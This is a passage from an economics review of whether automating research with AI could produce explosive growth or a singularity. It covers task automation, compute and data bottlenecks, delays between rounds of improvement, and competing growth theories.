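The maximum in the table quadruples each time the share of tasks left to people halves. Davidson and colleagues base their reply on this increase. They find that growth can still be explosive if machines take over tasks fast enough. The ratio of unautomated to automated tasks must fall at least (1−ε) times as fast as AI labour grows relative to human labour.

The two-input example shows where the condition comes from. At ε = 0.5, the gain from 1% more AI labour, divided by the gain from 1% more human labour, is

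[f/(1−f)]² / (X/H)

More AI labour lowers this ratio and more automation raises it. The two effects cancel if f/(1−f) rises with the square root of X/H, which means the ratio of human tasks to AI tasks falls half as fast as AI labour grows.

Suppose AI labour increases a hundredfold and the number of people stays the same. For a further 1% of AI labour to still add 0.5% to research effort, the ratio of human tasks to AI tasks must fall tenfold, from 1 to 0.1, which cuts people's share of the tasks from half to 9%. Research effort then rises about 30-fold, whereas it would only double if the split of tasks stayed the same. After a 10,000-fold increase in AI labour, people could have only 1% of the tasks. At Jones and Tonetti's ε of 0.3, the hundredfold increase would require the ratio to fall 25-fold.

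Slower automation weakens the loop but doesn't always stop it. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion still occurs if the cap set by the remaining human tasks rises faster than ideas get harder to find.

American history gives mixed evidence on whether automation can keep up. In a task model, capital's share of income equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more capital. Jones and Tonetti report that this share was 35% in 1950 and 42% in 2023, so automation in general has roughly kept pace with the growth of machines. The falling income share of computers suggests that, since 2000, they haven't taken over new tasks fast enough to match the growth in computing power. Computers are the more worrying precedent because AI labour is growing at a rate closer to that of computing power than of machinery in general.

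Recent AI progress looks more favourable. Tadepalli combines the length of tasks AI systems can complete with the distribution of task lengths in a set of 96 software and research tasks. If longer tasks follow the same distribution, each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If that length keeps doubling every 131 days, as it has since 2023, the share of work left to people would shrink about twelvefold a year. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so at ε = 0.5 roughly halving the human share each year would be enough.

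The margin is wide, but the estimate counts a task as automated when AI succeeds half the time. It is also based on work that people can do at a computer. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, notes that software developers can test almost everything digitally, while drugs and chips need physical tests. In drug and chip research, a model that handles longer computer tasks may not speed up the slowest part.

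A steady pace of automation, however fast, doesn't produce a singularity. If machines took over half of the remaining human tasks every year, the limit on research effort would quadruple every year at ε = 0.5. With r = 0.32, growth in ideas would settle at a constant rate of about 56% a year. Trammell and Korinek find the same pattern in goods production, where automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year gives exponential growth. Growth can be hyperbolic only if automation speeds up as AI labour does. That could happen if AI research also extends what AI can do, but not if the pace of automation depends on regulators or on how quickly firms reorganise.

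### Tasks that machines never take over

The reply fails if people must always do some necessary part of research. The ratio of unautomated to automated tasks then stops falling, and research effort approaches a fixed limit.

That limit could still be very high. If people still did 1% of the tasks, research effort at ε = 0.5 could reach 10,000 times what the same people would achieve doing everything themselves. With r at 0.32, the economy would eventually have about 19 times as many ideas as it would have had with no machines in research. At ε = 0.3, the limits are about 720 times the effort and eight times the ideas. Neither case produces a singularity, but either gain would be far larger than the rise in American productivity since 1948.

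Permanent human tasks have different effects in production than in research. If machines can do all the research but every factory needs people, the feedback loop continues when ideas make those people more productive, though r has to exceed 1. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas improve human work only slowly. In their simulations with permanent human tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year.

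Their private-business simulations include one version in which people always keep 3% of the tasks, one in which the human share shrinks towards zero, and one in which machines eventually do everything. The three paths of income are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so people might get little warning from the data.

Full automation may be further away than lists of today's tasks suggest. Trammell and Korinek note that new and often more complex tasks keep appearing, as web development and data science did. But they argue that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, so machines that matched all of them could do the new tasks too. Tasks for which customers specifically want a human, such as childcare or sport, are mostly in consumption rather than research. Human oversight is a harder case, because a society might require it in laboratories even when machines could do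 the job.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of choosing which hypothesis to test, and concludes that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. This conclusion is compatible with the reply from Davidson and colleagues. The disagreement is about how long it will take to automate those tasks and whether a few will remain.

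### Chips for experiments

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for their own thinking. Unlike human judgement, computing power can be bought with output. An economy that doubles its output can double the chips that run AI researchers and those that run their experiments, so research effort also doubles, whatever the value of ε. The loop through output therefore keeps the same exponent ξ and the same threshold.

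If a laboratory's stock of chips is fixed, better software lets it run more AI researchers, but they share the same computing power for experiments. If ε is 1 and experiments account for half of research, doubling the AI researchers raises research effort by only 41%, and the r needed for a software explosion rises from 1 to 2. Tadepalli lists central estimates of r for software that range from 0.8 to 4, so some would still exceed 2. If ε is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and none of these estimates would be high enough for an explosion.

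This could matter a lot in the simulation with a singularity within six years, where the combined loop gain was 1.33. If experiments tie software research completely to the supply of chips, software improves only as fast as computing power grows. The gain, recalculated for growth in computing power, then falls to about 0.65. Raising automation in the other sectors from 5% to about 8% would bring it back to 1. Hyperbolic growth is therefore still possible when research needs experiments, but it depends on automation outside software.

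Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of ε between computing power and labour in frontier AI research, using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If computing becomes cheaper relative to salaries, a company that minimises its costs will buy more computing per employee, and ε can be estimated from the size of that response.

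Their baseline version gives an ε of about 2.6, which would make computing and labour strong substitutes. Their alternative, which counts how many experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, gives an ε of −0.1. A negative ε is impossible in theory, but this estimate is well within the margin of error of zero. If ε is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

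The two versions give different results because a calculation became much cheaper, while a frontier experiment became more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. Companies increased their computing by more than enough to offset the lower price of a calculation, as buyers do when an input can easily replace others. But they also devoted more of their research budgets to computing even as frontier experiments became more expensive, which suggests that computing is hard to replace.

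Whitfill and Wu lean towards the alternative, because adding the size of the largest models wouldn't have changed the result so much if the baseline had been right. The data are too weak to settle the question. They cover only four companies, and the figures for research computing are based on OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training costs, applied to every company and year. If that ratio has changed much, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

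Better researchers might also need smaller experiments. If AI systems learned to predict a large model's behaviour from experiments a thousandth of the size, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. But to sustain an explosion with a fixed number of chips, the AI systems would have to keep shrinking the experiments as fast as the number of AI researchers grew.

### Data that only the economy produces

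Some knowledge comes from using a technology, such as how a new engine wears out or what customers do with a program. Trammell and Korinek suggest that information from real-world activity may be a gross complement to research labour and capital. If so, even a huge number of brilliant AI researchers would eventually need a larger economy to learn from. Recent progress in AI has relied heavily on text that people had put on the internet, and further progress may require records of what people learn in their jobs.

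Output doesn't exactly buy this information, but the information grows with output. If research effort ends up proportional to the available data, the growth rate of ideas becomes

g_A ∝ Y^λ / A^(1−φ)

This is the equation for research that runs on a yearly budget, so the loop through output has the same threshold as before. Progress in software research on fixed chips is limited by economic growth. If output and data grew by 3% a year and r for software were 1.25, software would eventually improve by less than 4% a year, compared with about 150% a year recently.

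Data can grow faster than output for a while. A company that starts recording every step its employees and AI agents take gets more information from the same amount of work, and AI researchers may learn more from each record. These gains could postpone the bottleneck for years, especially if companies now use only a small part of the information they produce.

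## Does the time each round of improvement takes prevent a singularity?

In every growth equation so far, feedback has been immediate. A new idea raises output the moment someone finds it, and a new machine starts doing research as soon as the economy pays for it. In practice there is a delay, because a company has to make the chips or train the new model before one discovery can speed up the next. Ord uses *generation time*, a term from the study of populations and epidemics, for the length of one full round of improvement. He argues that a loop can reach a singularity only if this time shrinks towards zero. The continuous-time proof for Γ > 1 doesn't cover loops with such delays.

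### Growth in steps

Suppose that A starts at 2 and follows

dA/dt = A²

If A starts at 2 and grows continuously at a rate of A², then A = 1/(0.5 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 0.5. If the gains instead arrive in steps, with A rising by A² once per period, A goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The number of digits roughly doubles each period, so growth is double-exponential. But A is finite on every date, because only finitely many rounds fit in before it and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of a steeper function than A², although the numbers would be larger.

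Doubling times are misleading here. On average, A doubles in 0.63 periods during the first round, 0.36 during the second and 0.18 during the third. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, yet there is no singularity, because each round contains about twice as many doublings as the one before. Ord therefore insists on measuring the generation time instead.

If rounds are short enough, the steps hardly matter at first. Suppose each round takes a hundredth of a period and adds a hundredth of A² to A. The path stays close to the hyperbola until it permanently departs from it around A = 100, where A doubles in a single round. The continuous equation is a good approximation only while growth per round is small.

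### A fixed delay

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add a delay to the software loop with a fixed stock of chips. New software takes a time D to deploy, so the number of AI researchers depends on how good the software was D months ago. The difficulty of further progress depends on how good it is now:

dS/dt = constant × S(t−D)^λ × S^φ

Measuring software on the scale B = S^(1−φ) removes the last term:

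dB/dt = constant × B(t−D)^r

During the first D months, the right-hand side depends only on past values, which are finite, so B stays finite too. The same argument applies to each later period of D months. Any fixed delay therefore rules out a singularity, however large r is.

The threshold stays at r = 1. If r is above 1, the logarithm of S eventually grows by a factor of r every D months, which is double-exponential growth. If r is below 1, growth slows, as it would without the delay. With an r of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Once growth has settled into this pattern, software that has improved a millionfold will reach about a trillionfold improvement 6.4 months later.

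A delay also changes the path of improvement long before the date of the singularity. In one of Li and colleagues' illustrations, software starts out improving at a rate that would double its quality every 4.5 months, and without a delay it reaches a singularity after 16.7 months. With a three-month delay, and no progress before the start, software at 16.7 months is only about ten times as good as it was at the start.

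Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. The effect of a small improvement in AI grows from one development cycle to the next if the feedback is stronger than the rise in research difficulty. The length of the cycle doesn't affect whether the effect grows, but it limits how fast. If the feedback is twice as strong as the rise in difficulty, the effect can at most double per cycle, however much research the laboratory does.

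The same reasoning applies to the loop through output. If new capital takes D years to become useful in research, ideas remain finite at every date. If Γ is above 1, their logarithm eventually grows by a factor of Γ every D years. The delay's effect depends on how fast the economy is already growing. The table assumes a five-year delay and ξ = 1/2, and compares research that uses capital from five years ago with research that uses today's capital.

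| Growth of capital per year | Capital available to research | Reduction in new ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 90% | 5% |
| 20% | 37% | 39% |
| 60% | 5% | 78% |

The continuous equations are therefore accurate enough at today's growth rates to show whether growth will start to accelerate, but they become unreliable once growth is fast. In the earlier example with a Γ of 2, capital grows by 20% a year 30 years before the singularity, so a five-year delay would substantially change those last three decades.

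### Rounds that get shorter

Rounds of improvement can get shorter, because an AI researcher that runs on a faster chip finishes its work sooner.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, based a model on this idea in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to keep doubling the speed of computers. Each doubling makes these researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the doublings take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 years and so on, which adds up to 4. After four years, there have been infinitely many doublings and computers are infinitely fast.

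Solomonoff left out the rising difficulty of research. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate for chips (1−φ = 0.2) and λ set to 1, each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before instead of 50%. All the doublings together would take 4.7 years instead of 4, so rising difficulty alone wouldn't prevent the singularity.

Ord's theorem gives the general condition. Let T1, T2, T3 and so on be the lengths of the rounds, and ΔA1, ΔA2, ΔA3 and so on the improvements they bring. There is a singularity if and only if

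T1 + T2 + T3 + … is finite, and ΔA1 + ΔA2 + ΔA3 + … grows without limit

A loop has to meet both conditions, no matter how far it exceeds one of them. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so there is no singularity, even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 2, A would still have 620 digits after three rounds, which take less than two years.

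Now suppose that the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. All the rounds together take about 101 years, and the sum of the improvements grows without limit, so there is a singularity. But the first million rounds take about 13 years and raise A by only 14. Knowing whether a loop has a singularity can therefore be of very little help in predicting how fast it grows over any period people would care about.

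### How short can a round get?

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that might improve AI differ in length. Developing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and finding a better way to train models takes months. An AI system can redesign its own *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. A model that kept rewriting its scaffold without being retrained would probably soon run out of improvements.

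The loop through output contains some of the slowest steps, since an economy has to build factories and power stations before it can run more machines. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop within AI research. Robots might build a factory much faster than people, but construction times can't keep halving forever.

The length of the shortest possible round matters more than whether there is one. If no round in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, the rounds get shorter for almost four years, and then computers double in speed every month. This is a 4,096-fold improvement each year, though not a singularity. If no round can take less than a year, computers only double in speed annually.

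Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially. As AI systems take over, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. When rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a faster exponential rate. For example, if every round brings a 10% improvement and rounds shorten from a year to a minimum of a month, growth rises from 10% to 214% a year. Progress finally levels off as AI approaches a ceiling.

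The faster exponential depends on each round bringing the same percentage improvement, which Ord considers plausible but not the only possibility. In the delayed versions of the growth models, the percentage improvement stays constant only exactly at the threshold. If the loop is stronger, each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last, and growth keeps accelerating after the rounds stop getting shorter. If the loop is weaker, the gains shrink and growth slows.

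### Physical limits

The ceiling could have many causes. Ord mentions the limits of silicon chips and of neural networks, a lack of training data, and the limited energy of a single star. AI might therefore stop improving far below the highest intelligence that physics allows.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) converts limits on power, cooling, memory and bandwidth into limits on the rate of improvement. One of them is Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer can use to erase one bit. At room temperature, a data centre with a gigawatt of power can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits per second. This is a distant limit for one data centre, and an economy with more output can build more data centres.

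Energy supply would limit the loop through output sooner. Trammell and Korinek put energy use at less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, which leaves room for about 12 doublings. If energy use rose in proportion to output, an economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in little more than a decade. Better technology could reduce the energy needed per unit of output, and solar panels in space could raise the supply, but neither would allow infinite output.

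### Exponents that change

Even without delays, whether a singularity occurs depends on what happens at every level of technology up to infinity, but data cover only a limited range. Ord objects that measured returns can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless we assume the exponents stay constant, because growth can be slow in one range and much faster in the next, or the reverse.

In the earlier example with a θ of 0.2, growth reaches 8% a year after a thousandfold increase in ideas. If θ then drops to zero because the easy discoveries have run out, growth stays at 8% forever, even though every measurement up to that point implied a singularity. Measurements can also wrongly imply that there will be no singularity. Bloom and colleagues' estimate gives a loop gain of 0.53, but if machines took over more tasks, α and ξ would both rise, and Γ could then pass 1.

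Anbar Jafari and colleagues propose using a laboratory's own records to estimate how steeply the speed of improvement rises with capability. In their model, an exponent above 1 leads to a singularity. But the proof requires the same lower bound on the speed of improvement to hold at every higher level of capability, which can't be established from past records. A measured exponent of 1.2, for example, would be evidence of acceleration only over the range of capability in the data.

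Rising growth rates aren't proof of a singularity either. Ord considers an AI system that improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the system would be about 310 times as good after a year, but it would never become infinitely good.

Cunningham and colleagues expect some accelerations to be temporary "growth spurts". If AI can improve only some of the processes involved in training a model, the others become a bottleneck, as tasks that still need humans do in research. Some processes also have little room left to improve. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

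Random variation makes acceleration hard to detect even if the exponents are constant. Li and colleagues model progress as separate discoveries that arrive at random times. If each discovery doubles the quality of software, an observer needs nine of them to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with an error rate of 5%. By then, about 91% of the expected wait for the singularity has passed. If each discovery instead improves quality by 1%, the observer can tell after about 40% of the wait. Both calculations assume that the observer knows the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be, so a real observer would probably take longer.

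### Fast growth without a singularity

Economists who use these models rarely expect infinite output, so Ord's theorem contradicts the models' mathematics more than the economists' beliefs. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities become infinite at a finite date, from a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour. Even if delays prevent an explosion, a loop gain above 1 still indicates self-sustaining acceleration for as long as the exponents keep their present values.

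Predicted dates are less reliable. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, the singularity comes within six years. If each round of chip improvement took two years, only three rounds would fit. Software can go through many more rounds in that time, but in the simulation its progress accelerates only if computing power also grows.

Burtsev's simulations show how fast growth can be with both a half-year delay and a limit on capability. Progress between two chosen levels of capability takes 72 years without feedback from AI to research, and less than six months with the strongest feedback Burtsev tries. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different possibilities, so these figures aren't forecasts.

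Ord also warns that AI progress could be dangerously fast even if its growth curve kept the same shape. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade of progress. Governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

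## Do other theories of growth reach the same result?

The condition Γ > 1 comes from semi-endogenous theory, which holds that the number of researchers has risen enormously without speeding up growth because ideas get harder to find. Rival theories explain this differently, and in some of them an economy could buy any number of machine researchers and still grow at a constant rate.

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth rarely use these rival theories. Trammell (2025), in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, points out that Davidson, Epoch AI and Trammell's own survey with Korinek all rely mainly on semi-endogenous models, although many growth theorists prefer a different explanation of growth.

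### More researchers, more products

Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, starts from Seabury Gilfillan's observation in the 1930s that inventors often solve the same problem in many ways. A book from 1901, for example, listed 20 mechanisms for guiding a piston rod. A larger market may therefore lead to more solutions to the same problem instead of faster improvement in any one of them. Each solution needs its own researchers to keep improving it.

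In Young's model, a firm has to invest in research before each period in which it sells a product. To multiply the product's quality by a factor G, it needs this many workers:

f × e^(μG)

Here f and μ are constants. The number of workers needed depends only on the proportional improvement, so doubling quality takes as many workers the hundredth time as the first. In the idea production function, this means φ is 1 for each product. But G rises only with the logarithm of the number of workers, so large teams achieve little more than small ones.

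Suppose that 1% better quality raises a product's sales by v%. Firms then add researchers until another 1% of quality would raise costs by v% too, which happens at

G = v/μ

Population doesn't appear in this formula. If it doubles, twice as many firms enter the market, so each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same speed. People still gain from the wider choice, because output per person is proportional to q × N^(1/v), where q is average quality and N is the number of products. If v is 3, doubling the population raises output per person by 26% but doesn't change long-run growth.

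Because of the logarithm, growth responds only weakly to extra workers. If a period lasts ten years and quality grows by 2% a year, G is 1.22. With 1,000 times as many workers on each product, quality would rise about fourfold per decade, or 15% a year. Another thousandfold increase would raise growth only to 21% a year.

Firms in the model wouldn't choose such large teams anyway. Suppose machines did all the work covered by the cost formula at a fixed price, while a constant number of people made the goods. An economy with twice the output would then develop twice as many products, each with the same research effort. With v at 3, 1% more output pays for 1% more products, which add a third of a percent to output. That increase pays for more products, which add a ninth of a percent, and so on. Growth therefore rises from 2% to 3% a year and stays there.

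### Profits that don't last

Another group of theories, called *Schumpeterian* after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, focuses on what Aghion and Howitt (2008), in *Product Variety*, describe as innovations that make old products obsolete. This process is *creative destruction*. A successful innovator has a monopoly until somebody else improves on the product, so the value of an innovation is

V = π / (i + x)

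where π is the yearly profit, i is the interest rate and x is the number of innovations per year in that product. If each innovation multiplies quality by z, growth is x × ln z.

Suppose an innovation earns $10 million a year and costs $50 million to develop, and the interest rate is 5%. Firms break even when x is 0.15, which means a new version about every seven years. If each version is 14% better than the last, quality grows by 2% a year. At twice that pace, each innovation would be worth only $29 million and firms would lose money on it, so they have no reason to hire more researchers even though they could afford to.

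Trammell and Korinek note that many Schumpeterian models already treat capital as the only input to research. Output buys all the research in these models, yet the growth rate is constant because innovations have to arrive slowly enough to be worth paying for.

Cheaper research would still raise growth: if AI halved the cost in the example to $25 million, x would rise to 0.35 and growth to 4.6% a year. Growth would keep accelerating only if the cost kept falling relative to profits. For growth to stay constant, the ratio of cost to profits must hold steady as the economy gets richer. This could happen because costs rise along with profits or because new products keep dividing up the market. A machine researcher with a fixed price makes rising costs less likely, so constant growth would depend more on new products dividing up the market.

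### Automating half of the process

The appendix to the chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones describes an economy in which AI could reduce growth. Innovation has two stages. A new general technology appears first, and human researchers then invent a product that uses it. AI speeds up only the technology stage. If that stage takes a years on average and the human stage takes b years, growth is

g = ln z / (a + b)

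With steps of 20% and five years for each stage, growth is 1.8% a year. If AI cuts a to zero and b stays at five years, growth doubles. But the next technology now arrives immediately, so researchers can start work on replacing each new product as soon as it goes on sale. Its inventor earns profits for a shorter time, fewer people go into research, and b rises. If b rises above ten years, growth is lower than before AI.

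The chapter goes further and concludes that as a falls to zero, so do human research and growth. That conclusion doesn't follow from its equations. When the technology stage takes no time, the equations reduce to the ordinary single-stage model of creative destruction, in which people still do research if it was worthwhile in the first place. So partial automation can raise or lower growth in this model but doesn't stop it.

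Aghion, Jones and Jones add that growth could become explosive again if machines also did the human stage. They note that if speeding up the technology stage cost money, nobody would pay to make it infinitely fast, because the human research that complements it would be disappearing.

AI might also change which innovations firms attempt. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), combining ideas from distant fields is riskier but produces larger advances. AI makes these combinations easier but also helps competitors replace the result sooner. Under some conditions, firms attempt more distant combinations as machines take over the first research tasks, then shift to small improvements once automation passes a threshold. Knowledge may still grow faster because innovations are more frequent, but in some simulations its growth rate rises and then falls.

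### Do products run out of improvements?

In Young's model, a fixed number of researchers can improve each product at a constant rate, so research productivity within any one product should be steady. But Bloom and colleagues found that it falls sharply, for example in computer chips.

In *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (2026), a revision of a 2025 paper, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues reply that the economy can replace exhausted products. Film cameras improved for decades until little was left to improve, and then digital cameras could be improved in new ways, through sensors and software. Research productivity can fall in every product while the economy keeps growing at a constant rate.

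In their model, existing firms improve their products until a random shock leaves them with no more ideas. Each year, this happens to about 23% of the firms that are still improving. New firms enter with products that are 87% as good as the current average but have room to improve. When the model is calibrated to American data, better quality accounts for 1.67 percentage points of the 2% annual growth and greater variety for 0.33 points. If population growth fell from 1% to zero, long-run growth would fall only to 1.78%, whereas in a semi-endogenous model without automation it would eventually stop.

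Making all research cheaper by the same proportion wouldn't change how fast products improve in this model. That speed depends on the cost of inventing a new product relative to developing an existing one, so if AI halved both costs, more firms would enter and each would improve its product as fast as before. But a 10% subsidy for development alone raises long-run growth by almost half a percentage point, while a 10% subsidy for inventing new products lowers it by 0.43 points, because the extra competition reduces the reward for improving any one product.

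The reply works only if the starting quality of new products rises in proportion to the current average quality. If new products all started at the same level, each replacement would lose the progress made so far, and the model would become semi-endogenous. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues cite evidence that newer American factories are more productive than older ones were when they opened. This supports the assumption for the past, but it doesn't show that each new generation of products will build on earlier progress as easily as the last.

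Statistical tests haven't settled the dispute either. Madsen (2007), in *Semi-Endogenous versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, found that a century of data from rich countries fit Schumpeterian theory but not semi-endogenous theory. *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* reached the opposite result with US data for 1953–2014. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed the earlier tests and found that much of the evidence favoured Schumpeterian theory, but that every study had limitations, such as using patents to measure knowledge. Herzer's own tests, on the United States and 19 rich countries, strongly favour semi-endogenous growth. The more recent tests therefore tend to favour the theory behind the inequality, but I don't put much weight on any of these tests because research effort and productivity both rise so smoothly.

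### Too many products

Trammell objects on theoretical grounds that if growth stays constant only because researchers spread over more and more products, an economy could speed up growth by making fewer products.

Suppose v is 3 and each product improves at a rate proportional to its number of researchers. An economy that abandoned seven-eighths of its products would lose half its output. The remaining products would each have eight times as many researchers, so growth would jump from 2% to 16% a year. Output would return to its old path in about five years and be far above it soon afterwards. The economy could then repeat the process. Trammell finds that in almost all models of this type, shrinking the range of products quickly enough would produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time.

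Narrowing the range of products would be hugely valuable, even though real products don't form a continuum that can shrink towards zero and a researcher can't move from shoes to jet engines overnight. Any country or large firm could have tried it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a Stanford working paper, estimates that under standard assumptions, permanently reducing variety to early modern levels would be worth about the same as a 100-fold increase in the level of consumption.

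This seems like a strong objection, because a theory of why growth is steady shouldn't imply that people have overlooked a hundredfold gain for centuries.

### Limits on improving a single product

A model can avoid this conclusion by assuming that adding researchers to any one product soon achieves almost nothing. Trammell credits Young's model with avoiding it this way, but the model rules out only infinite output. Young shows that the best policy would be to have fewer products and improve them faster. In the ten-year example, with future benefits discounted at 4% a year, this policy has several hundred times fewer products, and quality rises nearly fourfold per decade instead of 1.22-fold.

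A stricter version limits how fast any product can improve, however many researchers there are. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues added such a limit after Trammell and Jones pointed out the problem. Bloom and colleagues' estimates can't rule it out, because λ and 1−φ could both be close to zero and still have the same ratio. *The Extreme Inefficiency* calls such severely diminishing returns empirically questionable, and objects that assuming them comes close to assuming the answer, since adding researchers can hardly speed up growth if researchers barely matter.

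If there is a ceiling, automating research alone can raise growth only up to that ceiling. Trammell concludes that if machines also do all the production, growth is double-exponential at best, as in the earlier case where robots build robots while ideas arrive at a steady rate. For example, if the robot stock initially grows by 20% a year and the ceiling is 2%, the growth rate takes 35 years to double.

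This argument leaves out the benefits of variety. In Young's model, eight times as many workers make eight times as many products, and each worker's output doubles. If robots replaced the workers and the added variety also made robots cheaper to build, doubling the number of robots would raise output about 2.5-fold. Growth would then be hyperbolic even if no product improved. Trammell's limit therefore applies only if variety mostly benefits consumers, or if the benefit fades as the number of products grows.

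The ceiling might also rise with technology, since better computers could make it easier to divide up research. Trammell and Korinek write this as

g_A ∝ h(A) × f(K)

where f(K) has an upper limit but h(A) can keep rising. If h(A) rises as a power of A, growth is hyperbolic once again. Nobody has measured h.

### Wasted research

The alternative is to accept that the economy really has been extremely inefficient. Firms need a patent or trade secret to make a profit, so they keep inventing slightly different products instead of improving existing ones. If so, automated researchers could produce extremely fast growth by coordinating on a narrow range of products, even if they couldn't copy themselves and were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. The number of researchers that output can buy would matter much less than how they divide up the work.

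Hanson's *Variety Is Shallow* gives some support to the idea that variety is wasteful, arguing that people buy unusual products mainly for status. Trammell doubts that status is the main reason, since even pencils come in many brands, but agrees that the economy may produce too much trivial variety. Trammell still finds the idea that variety is wasteful much less plausible than a limit on how fast researchers can improve a product.

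Trammell's best guess is that research productivity has fallen mostly because ideas are getting harder to find, as semi-endogenous theory holds, but partly for other reasons. If so, the inequality is still the best starting point. But in some theories, hyperbolic growth requires more than the ability to buy researchers. The added researchers must also be able to speed up progress in existing products, and somebody must profit from paying them to do so.
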